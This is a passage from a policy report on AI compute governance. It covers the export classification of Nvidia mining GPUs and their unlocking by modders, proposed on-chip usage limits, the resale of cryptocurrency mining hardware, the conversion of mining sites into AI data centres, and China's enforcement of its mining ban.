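| Connection to the computer | About 32 GB/s | About 1 GB/s |

Xing recovered about half of the 32-bit speed by changing software, but found no way to recover the 64-bit speed. The card was therefore almost useless for simulations that need 64-bit numbers. It could still be useful for simulations limited mainly by memory, and niconiconi ran a fluid simulation on it.

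Xing then ran a language model with 1.5 billion weights and compared the card with an A100, scaled down to the same number of processing units or the same memory bandwidth. Reading the user's prompt depends mainly on arithmetic, and the card reached only 14% to 45% of the expected speed even after the software changes. Writing the answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the card reached 39% to 78% of the expected speed without those changes. Its energy use per word was comparable to the A100's. As with the H20, a limit that makes a chip bad at training can leave it useful for running models. The card's 8 gigabytes of memory restricted it more, because a model of about 8 billion weights fills them at 8 bits per weight.

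These limits lasted about five years. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that free software had raised the usable memory from 8 to 64 gigabytes on a card then selling for $250. In July, a user with eight restored cards had posted measurements on Nvidia's developer forum under the title *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Each card reached 162.7 TFLOPS at 16 bits and the full 12.6 at 32 bits, though 8-bit arithmetic remained slow.

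In November a developer went further by altering the hardware. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that nine of ten cards could then use all 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the developer also activated processing units that Nvidia had switched off. The work takes between one and 48 hours per card, involves soldering and can ruin the card. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the headline claim that a modified card beats an A100 rests on a single benchmark.

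Makers often switch off defective parts of a chip and sell it as a cheaper model. Ernicke notes that the tests can't show whether Nvidia limited these cards because of defects, to protect A100 sales, or both. Ten cards are a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the disabled memory worked.

The restored functions change where the card falls under the export rules. The figures below are the A100's TPP scaled by the number of active units, since both products run at the same peak clock speed.

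| State of the CMP 170HX | TPP | Density | Class if sold for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold, without usable matrix units | About 810 | 1.0 | Not covered |
| Matrix units restored | About 3,240 | 3.9 | 3A090.b |
| 80% more processing units as well | About 5,820 | 7.1 | 3A090.a |

The last version would have a TPP above the A100's 4,992. Nvidia said in its announcement that the CMP line would help miners "build the most efficient data centers", so an officer could reasonably treat the card as a data-centre product.

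Other products, including the H20 and the RTX 4090D, also rely on disabled circuits to stay below the thresholds. The 2026 reports about mining cards concern only the GA100, a design from 2020, and don't show that these newer chips have the same weakness. A drafter still has to decide whether disabled circuits count. Counting them would give the H20 at least the H100's TPP and would penalise makers for selling partly defective chips. Ignoring them, as the present calculation does, makes the classification depend on the circuits staying disabled, and someone may later restore them. A compromise would be to ignore them only if the maker can show that restoring them is impractical, and to reclassify the product if someone does it anyway.

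### A gaming card that refuses to train AI

Ethereum miners could not change the task, because every card had to compute exactly the hash that the network required. The limiter therefore had a fixed target. An AI developer can change the size of the matrices, the precision, the order of the steps and how the work is divided among cards, and the trained model only has to be good enough. A detector for AI training would be harder to write than one for Ethash, and the work would be easier to disguise.

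The developer's work also resembles what games do. Nvidia's gaming cards use their matrix units to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Notebookcheck reports that DLSS 5, which uses neural networks to improve lighting and faces, appeared in its first game on 3 September 2026 and takes a lot of computing power. A limit on all matrix multiplication would therefore slow games.

A narrower limit has existed for years. When a matrix unit multiplies 16-bit numbers, it can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Most training uses 32-bit totals because small errors add up, but games rarely need them. On GeForce cards of the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, using 32-bit totals halved the speed, according to Nvidia's published specifications. Some workstation cards with the same chips ran at full speed.

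In October 2026 modders removed this limit too, on all three series. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026) gives their results:

- The RTX 4090's peak rate doubled, from 165.6 to 331.6 TFLOPS, but real matrix work on another owner's card ran only 12% to 34% faster.
- One 16-bit format on the RTX 3090 Ti went from 87.5 to 157.4 TFLOPS, and ordinary 16-bit arithmetic gained 35%.
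- The RTX 2080 Ti gained 36% to 64%.

Harper (2026), in *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs*, calls the unlocked cards nearly as capable as professional ones for AI work. This description fits the cards' peak rates better than their measured gains. Chatbots generated answers at about the same speed as before because memory bandwidth still limited them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*.

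The half-speed limit had not kept people from using gaming cards for AI. TechSpot describes the used RTX 3090 as the usual choice for running models at home because it offers 24 gigabytes of memory cheaply. The limit also did not affect the 4090's export classification. BIS counts the highest theoretical speed in any mode, and the card's TPP of 5,285 was already based on the full rate with 16-bit totals. A maker who wanted a lower TPP would have to slow every mode, including those that games use.

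Blocking training on the chip would also make detection errors more serious. If the limiter wrongly slowed a popular game, the chipmaker would hear about it within hours, but it might never learn of a training run the limiter missed. The chipmaker would therefore have a strong reason to set the detector to flag fewer workloads.

### Limits that do not depend on recognising the task

When BIS widened the chip controls in October 2023, it asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful AI models. In response, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024 a "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data at full speed but have only a slow connection to chips outside the group. They also described offline licensing, under which a chip stops or slows after a certain amount of use unless its owner installs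 a new licence.

A fixed set requires no way to recognise AI. If each group can send 1 gigabyte per second to the outside, the 40 gigabytes that ordinary training of a 10-billion-weight model exchanges at each step would take at least 40 seconds. But INTELLECT-1's method, which exchanges 10 gigabytes every 100 steps, would average only a tenth of a second per step. The protection therefore depends on developers continuing to use ordinary training methods. A slow link matters even less for running models, because someone can split a large model by layers across several cards, which pass only small intermediate results between them.

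A fixed set is also hard to apply to a gaming card. The card has no fast links to cut, but it needs a fast expansion slot to load scenery and textures. The computer can use that same slot to relay data to another card. The CMP 170HX could have a very slow slot because Ethash sends almost no data through it.

Another approach would be to count a chip's operations and set a daily allowance. An RTX 4090 running its matrix units at full speed all day performs about 2.9 × 10^19 16-bit operations. A gamer who plays for four hours and uses a tenth of the matrix capacity performs a sixtieth of that. If the allowance were five times the gamer's use, a company would need at least 12 times as many cards to finish a training run in the same time. The allowance would also stop film studios, universities and hobbyists who run their cards overnight, and the gamer's margin would shrink as games used more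 matrix arithmetic. A gamer who used half the matrix capacity for four hours would use the whole allowance.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found three main designs for counting operations on the chip:

1. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which allows computation only while a licensed allowance lasts.
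2. A separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which checks the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip.
3. The performance counters that chips such as the H100 already contain, with added logic to enforce a maximum.

The case for such limits is strongest for AI accelerators. A limit built into a chip still applies after export, when a licence officer can no longer follow the chip. Governments could then allow sales to customers they would otherwise refuse. Under a treaty, inspectors would have a record of computing as well as a count of machines.

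### Cost, secrecy and tampering

The extra silicon would be cheap. Ansari cites a design with 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Nobody has yet published how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip by checking all its traffic. Designing, testing and administering the system would probably cost more than the silicon, since someone must issue licences to millions of chips and take responsibility for any that stop working by mistake.

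Time is a more serious obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years to put them into enough chips. If they started in January 2027, the limits would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Existing chips would have no limit, just as older GeForce cards had no mining limiter. Ansari judges that on-chip counting still needs research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), lists tamper-resistant hardware and restrictions on computing use among its unsolved problems.

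Buyers may also distrust a chip that can report on them or shut down. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied this, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the following week that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware meant to reveal large private AI projects could also be used to monitor people with legitimate purposes. An offline licence with a simple allowance would reveal less than workload reporting, but an inspector could not use it to learn what the owner had computed.

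Mining cards give some idea of how much protection against tampering to expect. Their owners included hobbyists with $250 cards and plenty of time. At the slowest rate Ernicke reports, 48 hours per card, 100 workbenches could alter 10,000 cards in 200 days, which would hardly deter a government. The performance counters in existing chips are easier to reach, and Ansari considers them the weakest design against a determined opponent.

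Ansari therefore recommends that governments aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals international nuclear inspectors use, instead of hardware that nobody can break. Such a seal works only if an inspector can return to check it. A treaty could provide for those visits, but a buyer of smuggled chips will not admit inspectors, and inspecting gaming cards in private homes is not realistic.

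## Hardware resold after mining crashes

A graphics card keeps its export classification when its owner sells it. Cryptocurrency price crashes in 2018 and 2022 put large numbers of used cards on the market, and buyers found many new uses for them. Mining companies also had ASICs that were no longer profitable and had almost no other use. The companies' buildings, which have large power connections, are now being converted into AI data centres.

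### The crashes of 2018 and 2022

The price of Ethereum's coin fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to under $100 that December. Miners stopped buying gaming cards and began selling the ones they had. In November 2018, Nvidia told investors that unsold cards had piled up at its distributors after the boom.

The 2022 crash had two stages. Ether, Ethereum's coin, lost about two thirds of its value between April and June. On 15 September, Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, in which owners of the coin lock up a deposit for the right to confirm transactions. Proof of stake needs very little computing, and every card mining Ethereum lost that income the same day.

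The network's hash rate had reached 1,000 trillion hashes per second earlier that year, according to Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* (2022), but it had fallen to 874 trillion by 7 September (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, 2023). Many owners had begun selling early. A week before the change, Harper and Vera (2022) reported in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* that the average eBay price of an RTX 3090 had fallen 68% in a year.

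### How much computing power Ethereum left idle

The table gives a range for the number of cards on the network, estimated from its hash rate because nobody counted them. It shows how many cards the network would have needed if all of them were older AMD cards, and how many if all were newer Nvidia cards.

| | All AMD RX 580 (2017) | All Nvidia RTX 3070 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash rate per card | 30 million per second | 62 million per second |
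| Cards for 874 trillion per second | 29.1 million | 14.1 million |
| TPP per card | About 200 | About 1,300 |
| Total TPP | 5.8 billion | 18.3 billion |
| H100s with the same TPP | About 365,000 | About 1.16 million |

The newer fleet has half as many cards but three times the TPP, because the 3070 has matrix units and the RX 580 has none. The real fleet was probably a mixture, since Harper and Vera put its average energy use at 2.55 joules per million hashes, between the 3070's figure of about 1.9 and the RX 580's of three or more. The card counts in both columns are slightly too high because some miners used Ethash ASICs. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that ASICs much more efficient than GPUs arrived only late in Ethereum's mining years.

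The fleet's memory bandwidth is easier to estimate, because every Ethash hash reads 8,192 bytes on any card. At 874 trillion hashes per second, the network read about 7.2 billion gigabytes per second, equal to the combined memory bandwidth of 2.1 million H100s.

The end of Ethereum mining released more than ten million cards at once, whereas IAPS thought a buyer could collect at most millions in ten years. None of these cards needed a licence under 3A090. Even the RTX 3090 has a TPP of only about 2,280, and Nvidia sold it for games. The faster RTX 4090 went on sale four weeks after mining ended, so it was not among them.

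### Why the usable share was much smaller

A miner needed only enough memory to hold Ethash's dataset, which had grown past 5 gigabytes by 2022. Most mining cards therefore had 6 to 12 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits needs at least nine 3070s, which have 8 gigabytes each. For a single user, these cards work one after another, each reading its part of the model at 448 gigabytes per second. Together they can read all the weights about six times per second, producing one token each time, while one H100 can read them 48 times per second. With many users at once, all nine cards can stay busy and the gap narrows.

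Slow links are an additional problem for training. Ethash needs hardly any data from the computer, so miners commonly attached each card through a single lane of the expansion slot, which carries at most about 1 gigabyte per second. Exchanging the results of one ordinary training step for a 10-billion-weight model would take at least 40 seconds over such a lane, compared with less than a twentieth of a second over an H100's links.

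A buyer could move the cards into better computers. At eight cards per server, fourteen million cards would need about 1.8 million servers, which would cost $3.5 billion at an assumed $2,000 each. Harper and Vera valued all the hardware on the network at about $8 billion. Electricity would add to the cost, since 14.1 million RTX 3070s at full power draw about 3.1 gigawatts, nearly four times as much as H100s with the same total TPP.

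The RTX 3090s, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, were the most useful cards in the fleet for large models. Their share of the network is unknown. If they supplied a tenth of its hash rate, there were about 770,000 of them, with a combined TPP matching about 110,000 H100s. That is a tenth of the high estimate in the table, and one buyer would have to get every card to reach it.

### Where the cards went

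Kiffer and colleagues tracked the miners who switched to other currencies by converting each currency's hash rate into its Ethash equivalent, using benchmarks of twelve popular cards, and looking for jumps. On the day of the change, other networks gained at least 41% of Ethereum's former hash rate. Ethereum Classic alone went from about 50 trillion to 308 trillion hashes per second. Five months later, at least 12% of the old hash rate was still being used for mining, though the income per hash had fallen by almost 88%.

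Harper and Vera had predicted something similar, calculating that the three best alternatives could take in 139 trillion hashes per second, or 16% of the total, before the average miner stopped making money. Some owners kept mining at a loss. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts by people who were speculating on a recovery, using the heat to warm their homes or mining out of conviction.

The remaining cards, up to 88% of the fleet, are much harder to trace. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported before the change that small-scale and individual miners still made up most of the network. These miners could put a card back into a gaming PC or sell it online without leaving a public record. In mid-2022, technology news sites described miners in China auctioning used cards on livestreams.

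Some of the cards in China probably ended up doing AI work. IAPS cites reports that Chinese resellers were stockpiling gaming cards and that workshops were replacing their memory chips. Using chips with twice the capacity would double a 3070's memory to 16 gigabytes, easing its main limitation. But these reports don't distinguish former mining cards from new ones, and no published evidence shows anyone gathering old mining cards for a large training run.

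### From Ethereum mining to AI cloud

CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, began as an Ethereum miner. Three men with backgrounds in commodity trading founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said it grew from hundreds of GPUs to "tens of thousands via strategic acquisitions of distressed hardware" during the crash of 2018 and 2019 (NBC New York, *Nvidia turned CoreWeave into a major player in AI*, 2025). CoreWeave therefore built its first fleet largely from other miners' cards.

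CoreWeave's move into AI began when an acquaintance who knew it had spare capacity asked if it could run the AI model behind a text adventure game, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. The company also took on video rendering, and for a time it mined Ethereum only when no paying customer needed the GPUs. It closed the mining unit in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

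An export officer who examined those GPUs in 2019 could not have sorted them into mining and AI hardware, because the same card might do both on the same day. CoreWeave's later growth came from newly bought accelerators such as the H100, not from the old cards. Its revenue for the whole of 2022 was $16 million. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $3.66 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). From its mining business, CoreWeave mainly kept its experience of running GPUs, its premises and its relationship with Nvidia.

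Other miners had less success at first. Kiffer and colleagues report that two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and scientific computing after the change and that both announced major losses.

### What happens to old mining ASICs

A mining ASIC can only mine, so its owner runs it, sells it to another miner or scraps it, depending on the price of electricity. Miners measure income by the "hashprice", the daily revenue from a petahash (a thousand trillion hashes) per second. In 2026 nicosmid put it well below $40, compared with $200 to more than $400 in 2021.

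When miners earn $40 a day for each quadrillion hashes per second, a machine that makes a trillion hashes per second earns four cents a day. If it uses 34 joules per trillion hashes, it draws 34 watts and uses about 0.82 kilowatt-hours a day, so it covers its electricity bill only if a kilowatt-hour costs less than 4.9 cents. The table gives the same calculation for four Bitmain machines.

| Machine | Joules per trillion hashes | Highest affordable electricity price at $40 | At $300 |
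|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 (2016) | 98 | 1.7 cents | 13 cents |
| Antminer S19 (2020) | 34 | 4.9 cents | 37 cents |
| Antminer S21 Pro (2024) | 15 | 11 cents | 83 cents |
| Antminer S23 (2026) | 11 | 15 cents | 114 cents |

When the hashprice falls, an S19 running on electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour loses money, but a buyer who pays 4 cents can still run it profitably. Machines therefore move to places with cheaper power, as they did after China's 2021 mining ban. An S9 now needs almost free electricity to be profitable. Apart from hashes, a mining ASIC produces only heat, which some owners use to warm buildings.

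The 2026 slump has shown that these machines are worth little to anyone but a miner. Core Scientific, a US mining company that is leaving the business, wrote down its mining assets by $266.5 million in the first quarter (Chowdhary, 2026, *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*). It then lost another $41.9 million by ending a contract to buy new mining chips. Sellers of used machines also compete with new ones, because Bitmain and MicroBT have had excess stock, according to nicosmid.

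TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) estimates that listed mining companies shed about 56 million trillion hashes per second in the first half of 2026, the output of about 240,000 S21 Pros or nearly 600,000 S19s. Their hash rate fell by 15% and the whole network's by 10%, which is consistent with some machines going to smaller operators but doesn't prove it. These machines have a TPP of zero, so a rule about AI chips can ignore their resale.

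### Mining sites that became AI data centres

The power used for mining has proved much easier to reuse than the hardware. When Ethereum gave up mining, its supporters said that it had cut its energy use by more than 99%. The blogger dshr (2022) estimated that emissions from all cryptocurrencies fell by only about 35%, because most of the power moved to Bitcoin mining.

TheEnergyMag notes that Bitcoin miners switched off machines in earlier slumps because electricity cost more than the machines earned, whereas in 2026 many are doing so because AI offers a higher and steadier return on the same power.

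Core Scientific went bankrupt in the 2022 crash and emerged from bankruptcy in January 2024. That March it agreed to lease a site in Austin, Texas, to CoreWeave, and the arrangement has since grown to about 590 megawatts. Core Scientific had supplied about 350 megawatts of that by March 2026 and was billing customers for 485 megawatts by the end of September, according to Chowdhary. In July, Core Scientific (2026) announced that it had signed 15-year agreements with AMD for about 530 megawatts at five sites, worth more than $14 billion. It expects to deliver the first of that space in the first half of 2027 and to stop mining by the end of 2026.

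The two contracts should bring in about $1.8 billion a year when complete, or about $1.6 million per megawatt. At a hashprice of $40, a megawatt of S21 Pros would earn about $970,000 a year before electricity and hardware costs. A megawatt of S19s would earn about $430,000, roughly the cost of its electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

If one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 485 megawatts can run about 240,000 chips. At a TPP of 36,000 each, they would have the same total TPP as about 550,000 H100s. One former mining company's sites could therefore hold as much TPP as the low estimate for all of Ethereum's cards, or about half as much as the high estimate, and the chips would have the fast memory and links that the old cards lacked.

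Other companies have taken different routes:

- IREN rents out its own AI chips instead of leasing space. Chowdhary reports that its AI revenue grew 182% in one quarter, to about $200 million, while its mining revenue fell 58% to $28 million. It aims to complete most of the change by 31 December 2026.
- Bitfarms, a Canadian miner, became the US company Keel Infrastructure in April 2026. It finished closing its US mines in the second quarter, but the AI revenue meant to replace them had not yet arrived, according to TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates*.
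- AiOnX, a data-centre developer, paid $500 million for a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets in order to convert its sites, as Amir (2026), in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*, reports.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* reported that the big mining companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year.

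### What a conversion replaces and what it costs

Chowdhary writes that AI tenants pay for the same buildings, grid connections and cooling systems that miners used. That is right about the grid connections but generous about the rest. Tully (2026), in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, describes a much more drastic plan at Keel, which is to demolish the mines, sell the machines and put up new plants on the same sites. (Tully calls the machines GPUs, but Bitcoin miners use ASICs.)

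Mining machines and AI accelerators need different buildings. Mining machines can be air-cooled boxes that draw about 3.5 kilowatts each and sit on shelves in a shed. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws around 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A mine that loses power for an hour loses an hour's income, but a power cut at an AI site can stop a training run across thousands of chips, so AI sites normally have batteries and generators. They also need fast fibre connections, which a mine can do without.

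Commonly quoted construction costs are under $1 million per megawatt for a mining shed and about $10 million for an AI data centre. A megawatt powers about 500 Blackwell chips, which cost $15 million at $30,000 each. At these rates, filling 590 megawatts costs about $6 billion for buildings and $9 billion for chips, though CoreWeave buys the chips for its own contract. TheEnergyMag counted roughly $30 billion of capital spending by listed miners and comparable AI companies.

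The old site saves time more than money. A large new grid connection can take years to obtain, and the miner already has one.

### Nvidia's sales figures

Sellers' accounts list gaming, data-centre and other sales separately, but they are an imperfect guide for regulators because gaming revenue can include sales to miners. In May 2022 the SEC (2022), which regulates US financial markets, announced a settlement with Nvidia over two consecutive quarterly reports from 2017, during a mining boom. Both showed strong growth in gaming revenue. The SEC found that Nvidia had information that miners were a significant cause of the growth and did not disclose it.

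Some buyers of Nvidia's gaming cards used them to mine currencies such as ether and Zcash, according to Dechert's *SEC Tags Nvidia for Alleged Disclosure Insufficiencies in its Cryptocurrency Mining Business*. Nvidia had mentioned mining demand in other parts of its business, which the SEC thought made investors more likely to assume that mining was not affecting its gaming business. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

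In January 2019 an analyst at RBC Capital Markets estimated that Nvidia had earned about $1.95 billion from mining over roughly a year and a half, more than three times the $602 million that Nvidia had attributed to mining.

Nvidia's CMP mining cards made its accounts only slightly more informative about sales to miners. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) calculates that $526 million of CMP sales would provide about 28 trillion hashes per second, which is about 3% of the network's hash rate just before mining ended. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. Most of the cards miners bought must therefore have appeared in the accounts as ordinary graphics cards.

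The SEC case suggests that a seller may know more than it publishes. A licensing agency could require the seller to report its own estimates of who is buying, and penalize it for withholding them. Those estimates would still cover only the first buyer, who is often a distributor.

### What this means for counts and registers

Some proposals for governing AI would count chips when the maker first sells them. A count limited to chips above the 3A090 thresholds would have excluded every card in the Ethereum estimate. If the count had covered all cards, 14 to 29 million entries would have gone out of date within months as miners sold their cards, mostly to gamers.

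Large resales would be a better target than individual cards. A government could require dealers to report selling a single buyer, for example, more than 1,000 cards with a TPP above 1,000 within a year. The TPP limit would exclude cards like the RX 580. The rule would catch buyers like CoreWeave in 2018 and 2019 if they bought comparable cards today. It would miss a buyer who gradually collected cards from thousands of small miners without using a dealer.

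Pearl mining could produce the next large resale. Basu estimates its network at about 320,000 RTX 3090s, which together have the same TPP as about 46,000 H100s. That is far less than Ethereum's total, but all of Pearl's machines can multiply matrices quickly. If Pearl's price collapses, officials may want to know who buys the machines.

A register of buildings should record the size of each site's power connection as well as the machines inside. Keel is preparing its closed US mines for AI data centres, but a register of AI chips would have nothing to list there yet. An exemption for mining sites should end when the operator signs an AI lease or applies to build, rather than when the first accelerator arrives. Converting a site takes long enough for the earlier date to be useful. After its first CoreWeave agreement, Core Scientific took about two years to supply 350 megawatts, and it announced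 the AMD agreements months before it expected to deliver any space.

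## What the enforcement of mining bans shows

Several governments have banned cryptocurrency mining or limited it to licensed sites. To enforce these rules, officials had to find and stop one kind of computing among many, as they would under a limit on AI training. China, which has the longest experience, banned mining in 2021 and could rely on state-owned power and telecoms companies to help. In late 2026 it still had about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining.

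### China's campaign since 2021

On 21 May 2021 a financial stability committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading. It did so partly because officials had concluded that mining farms were raising demand for coal in some areas and encouraging illegal, dangerous coal extraction, according to *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune.

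The provinces acted first. Inner Mongolia opened a platform for the public to report miners and soon proposed tough penalties, as Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) describes. In June, Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days, and officials in Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan gave similar orders.

Two national notices followed in September. 广东省高等教育学会信息网络专业委员会's *虚拟货币“挖矿”活动防治指南*, a guide for universities in Guangdong, dates them to 3 and 15 September. The first, from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and ten other bodies, dealt with mining, and the second, from the central bank and nine others, dealt with trading.

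China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) reports that the mining notice banned new projects and required existing ones to close by a deadline. The notice also barred power stations from supplying miners, banks from financing them, and anyone from mining under the name of a data centre. Officials also had to distinguish mining from blockchain, big data and cloud computing, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The notice defined mining as the use of special machines to produce virtual currency. This definition fits ASICs well, but officials also pursued people who mined on ordinary computers.

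By the end of 2021 most of the large mines had gone, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*, an article from the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. But the campaign has continued, and in December 2025 mines in Xinjiang shut down during a central government inspection, according to industry sources quoted in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025).

In February 2026 eight agencies replaced the central bank's 2021 notice with a new one, according to *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026). The new notice still makes provincial governments mainly responsible for enforcement. It also keeps the policy of closing existing mining projects and banning new ones, according to the lawyers 廖 and 夏 (2026) in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*. That November the central bank's governor told lawmakers about further efforts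 to curb mining, EconoTimes reported in *China’s State Council Details Oversight of Tokenization, Virtual Currencies*.

### How officials found the miners

The easiest trail to follow is a miner's internet connection. On a network making 1,000 exahashes per second (EH/s, where an exahash is a million trillion hashes), one Antminer S21 Pro would win a block about once in 80 years. Most miners therefore join a pool, a service that combines many machines and shares the rewards. Each machine keeps a connection to the pool open day and night to receive work and report near misses, which prove its effort. Officials can trace it in four steps:

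1. The telecoms regulator looks for traffic between local internet addresses and known pools.
2. The internet provider identifies the customer behind each address.
3. The power company checks that customer's electricity use.
4. Inspectors visit the site.

In October 2021 the telecoms regulator in Jiangsu province reported 4,502 addresses connected with mining. Together they sent about 137 megabits per second to pools and used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Huanqiu. That is about 30 kilobits per second and 2.4 kilowatts per address, less power than one large mining machine draws. The traffic was far too small to stand out by volume, so the regulator needed to know the pools' addresses. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that about a fifth of the Jiangsu addresses belonged to public institutions and that all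 of the mining used only 0.01% of the province's electricity.

Large mines are easier to find from electricity records. Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021 and estimated that this would save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The average project therefore drew about 17 megawatts, more than all of Jiangsu's 4,502 addresses combined.

Electricity records do not reveal a mine that buys power directly from a generator. In Yunnan, small hydropower stations were supplying Bitcoin miners illegally. The provincial energy bureau said in December 2021 that it had ended these sales and expected this to save about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equal to a constant load of about 230 megawatts.

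Market regulators checked business registrations, and banks watched for unusual payments because miners have to sell their coins to pay their bills.

Zhejiang province published unusually detailed results. According to Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts dozens of state-owned entities for mining crypto*, the province's internet authority found 4,699 mining addresses in July 2021, of which 183 belonged to 78 state entities. Inspectors visited 20 of those entities without warning and found that 14 were mining deliberately. Across all the inspections, 34 entities were mining deliberately, and another 32 had computers infected with software that mined for someone else. The authorities seized 68 machines and penalised 48 people.

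The network evidence was therefore good at detecting mining but poor at identifying who was responsible. Of the 66 entities, 32 were victims of malware, so an official who punished all of them based on their traffic would have wrongly punished those 32.

In November 2021 the NDRC told provinces to investigate mining in the server rooms of state organisations, and universities set up their own monitoring. Harbin Engineering University's *虚拟货币“挖矿”行为日常监测与处置规范* (2022) assigns staff to search traffic logs, run threat-detection software, block connections to mining pools and trace the machines responsible.

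Miners can make this search harder. In *Poster*, a study of mining on campus networks, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain that proxies and private pools often change their names and addresses, so blacklists go out of date and produce both misses and false alarms. Most pools also accept encrypted connections, so software that reads the contents of network traffic usually cannot recognise them.

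### Punitive electricity prices

The September 2021 notice raised miners' electricity price by at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Hainan set the surcharge at 0.80 yuan and Zhejiang at 0.50, according to PYMNTS's *China’s Zhejiang Province Hikes Electric Rates for Crypto Miners*. Some internet users took the Zhejiang surcharge to mean that mining was legal again, and officials had to explain that it was still banned.

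The effect of a surcharge depends on how profitable mining is. At the high mining incomes of 2021, an Antminer S19 could have run profitably even with Hainan's surcharge, about 12 US cents at the time, on top of an ordinary industrial electricity price of around 10 cents. At 2026 incomes, the lowest surcharge, now about 4 cents, makes the same machine unprofitable almost anywhere, though a more efficient S23 could still be profitable.

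A surcharge also works only on miners the power company has already identified. It has no effect on those who steal electricity or buy it directly from a small power station.

### Mines disguised as data centres

Local governments in China have offered data centres cheap land, tax breaks and low electricity prices, so miners had good reasons to call their mines data centres even before the ban. Chipmakers have the opposite incentive, because US export rules are stricter for chips they sell for data centres.

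The best-documented case of disguised mining was in Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. After the Bitcoin boom of late 2017, the city's Communist Party secretary, Xiao Yi, and a local businessman, Lin Qingxing, signed an agreement with Genesis Mining. According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), the agreement covered two phases of "supercomputing" data centres and an investment of more than $1.6 billion. The city said the site would house half a million "super servers" and did not mention mining.

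Xiao presented the company as a model of the digital economy and told it to "put up a performance" for visiting officials, according to Chinese state television, cited in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023). The company posed as a big data and cloud computing business while using a tenth of the city's electricity. Prosecutors said Xiao also had government departments fabricate statistical reports to hide the mine, according to Coinlive.

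Genesis later sued for the return of 560,000 GPUs and 60,580 Antminer S9s. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each S9 and an assumed 120 watts for each GPU, the machines would draw about 150 megawatts. The power company must have noticed a customer that large. Officials who relied on its reports could see that the customer used a lot of electricity, but they had to trust the city about what the customer was doing with it.

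A contract dispute did more than any inspection to expose the mine. In September 2018 Lin's company stopped paying Genesis its mining income and kept it. Genesis sued the following year and asked the German embassy for help. The case reached China's Supreme People's Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million GPUs. The publicity drew senior officials' attention to what the site was for.

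In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking more than 125 million yuan (about $17 million) in bribes. It added six years for abuse of power, which included helping mining companies with subsidies, funding and guaranteed electricity, according to *Former adviser jailed for bribery* (Cao, 2023). Although the bribery brought the heavier sentence, Xiao became the most senior official in China to be punished for supporting mining.

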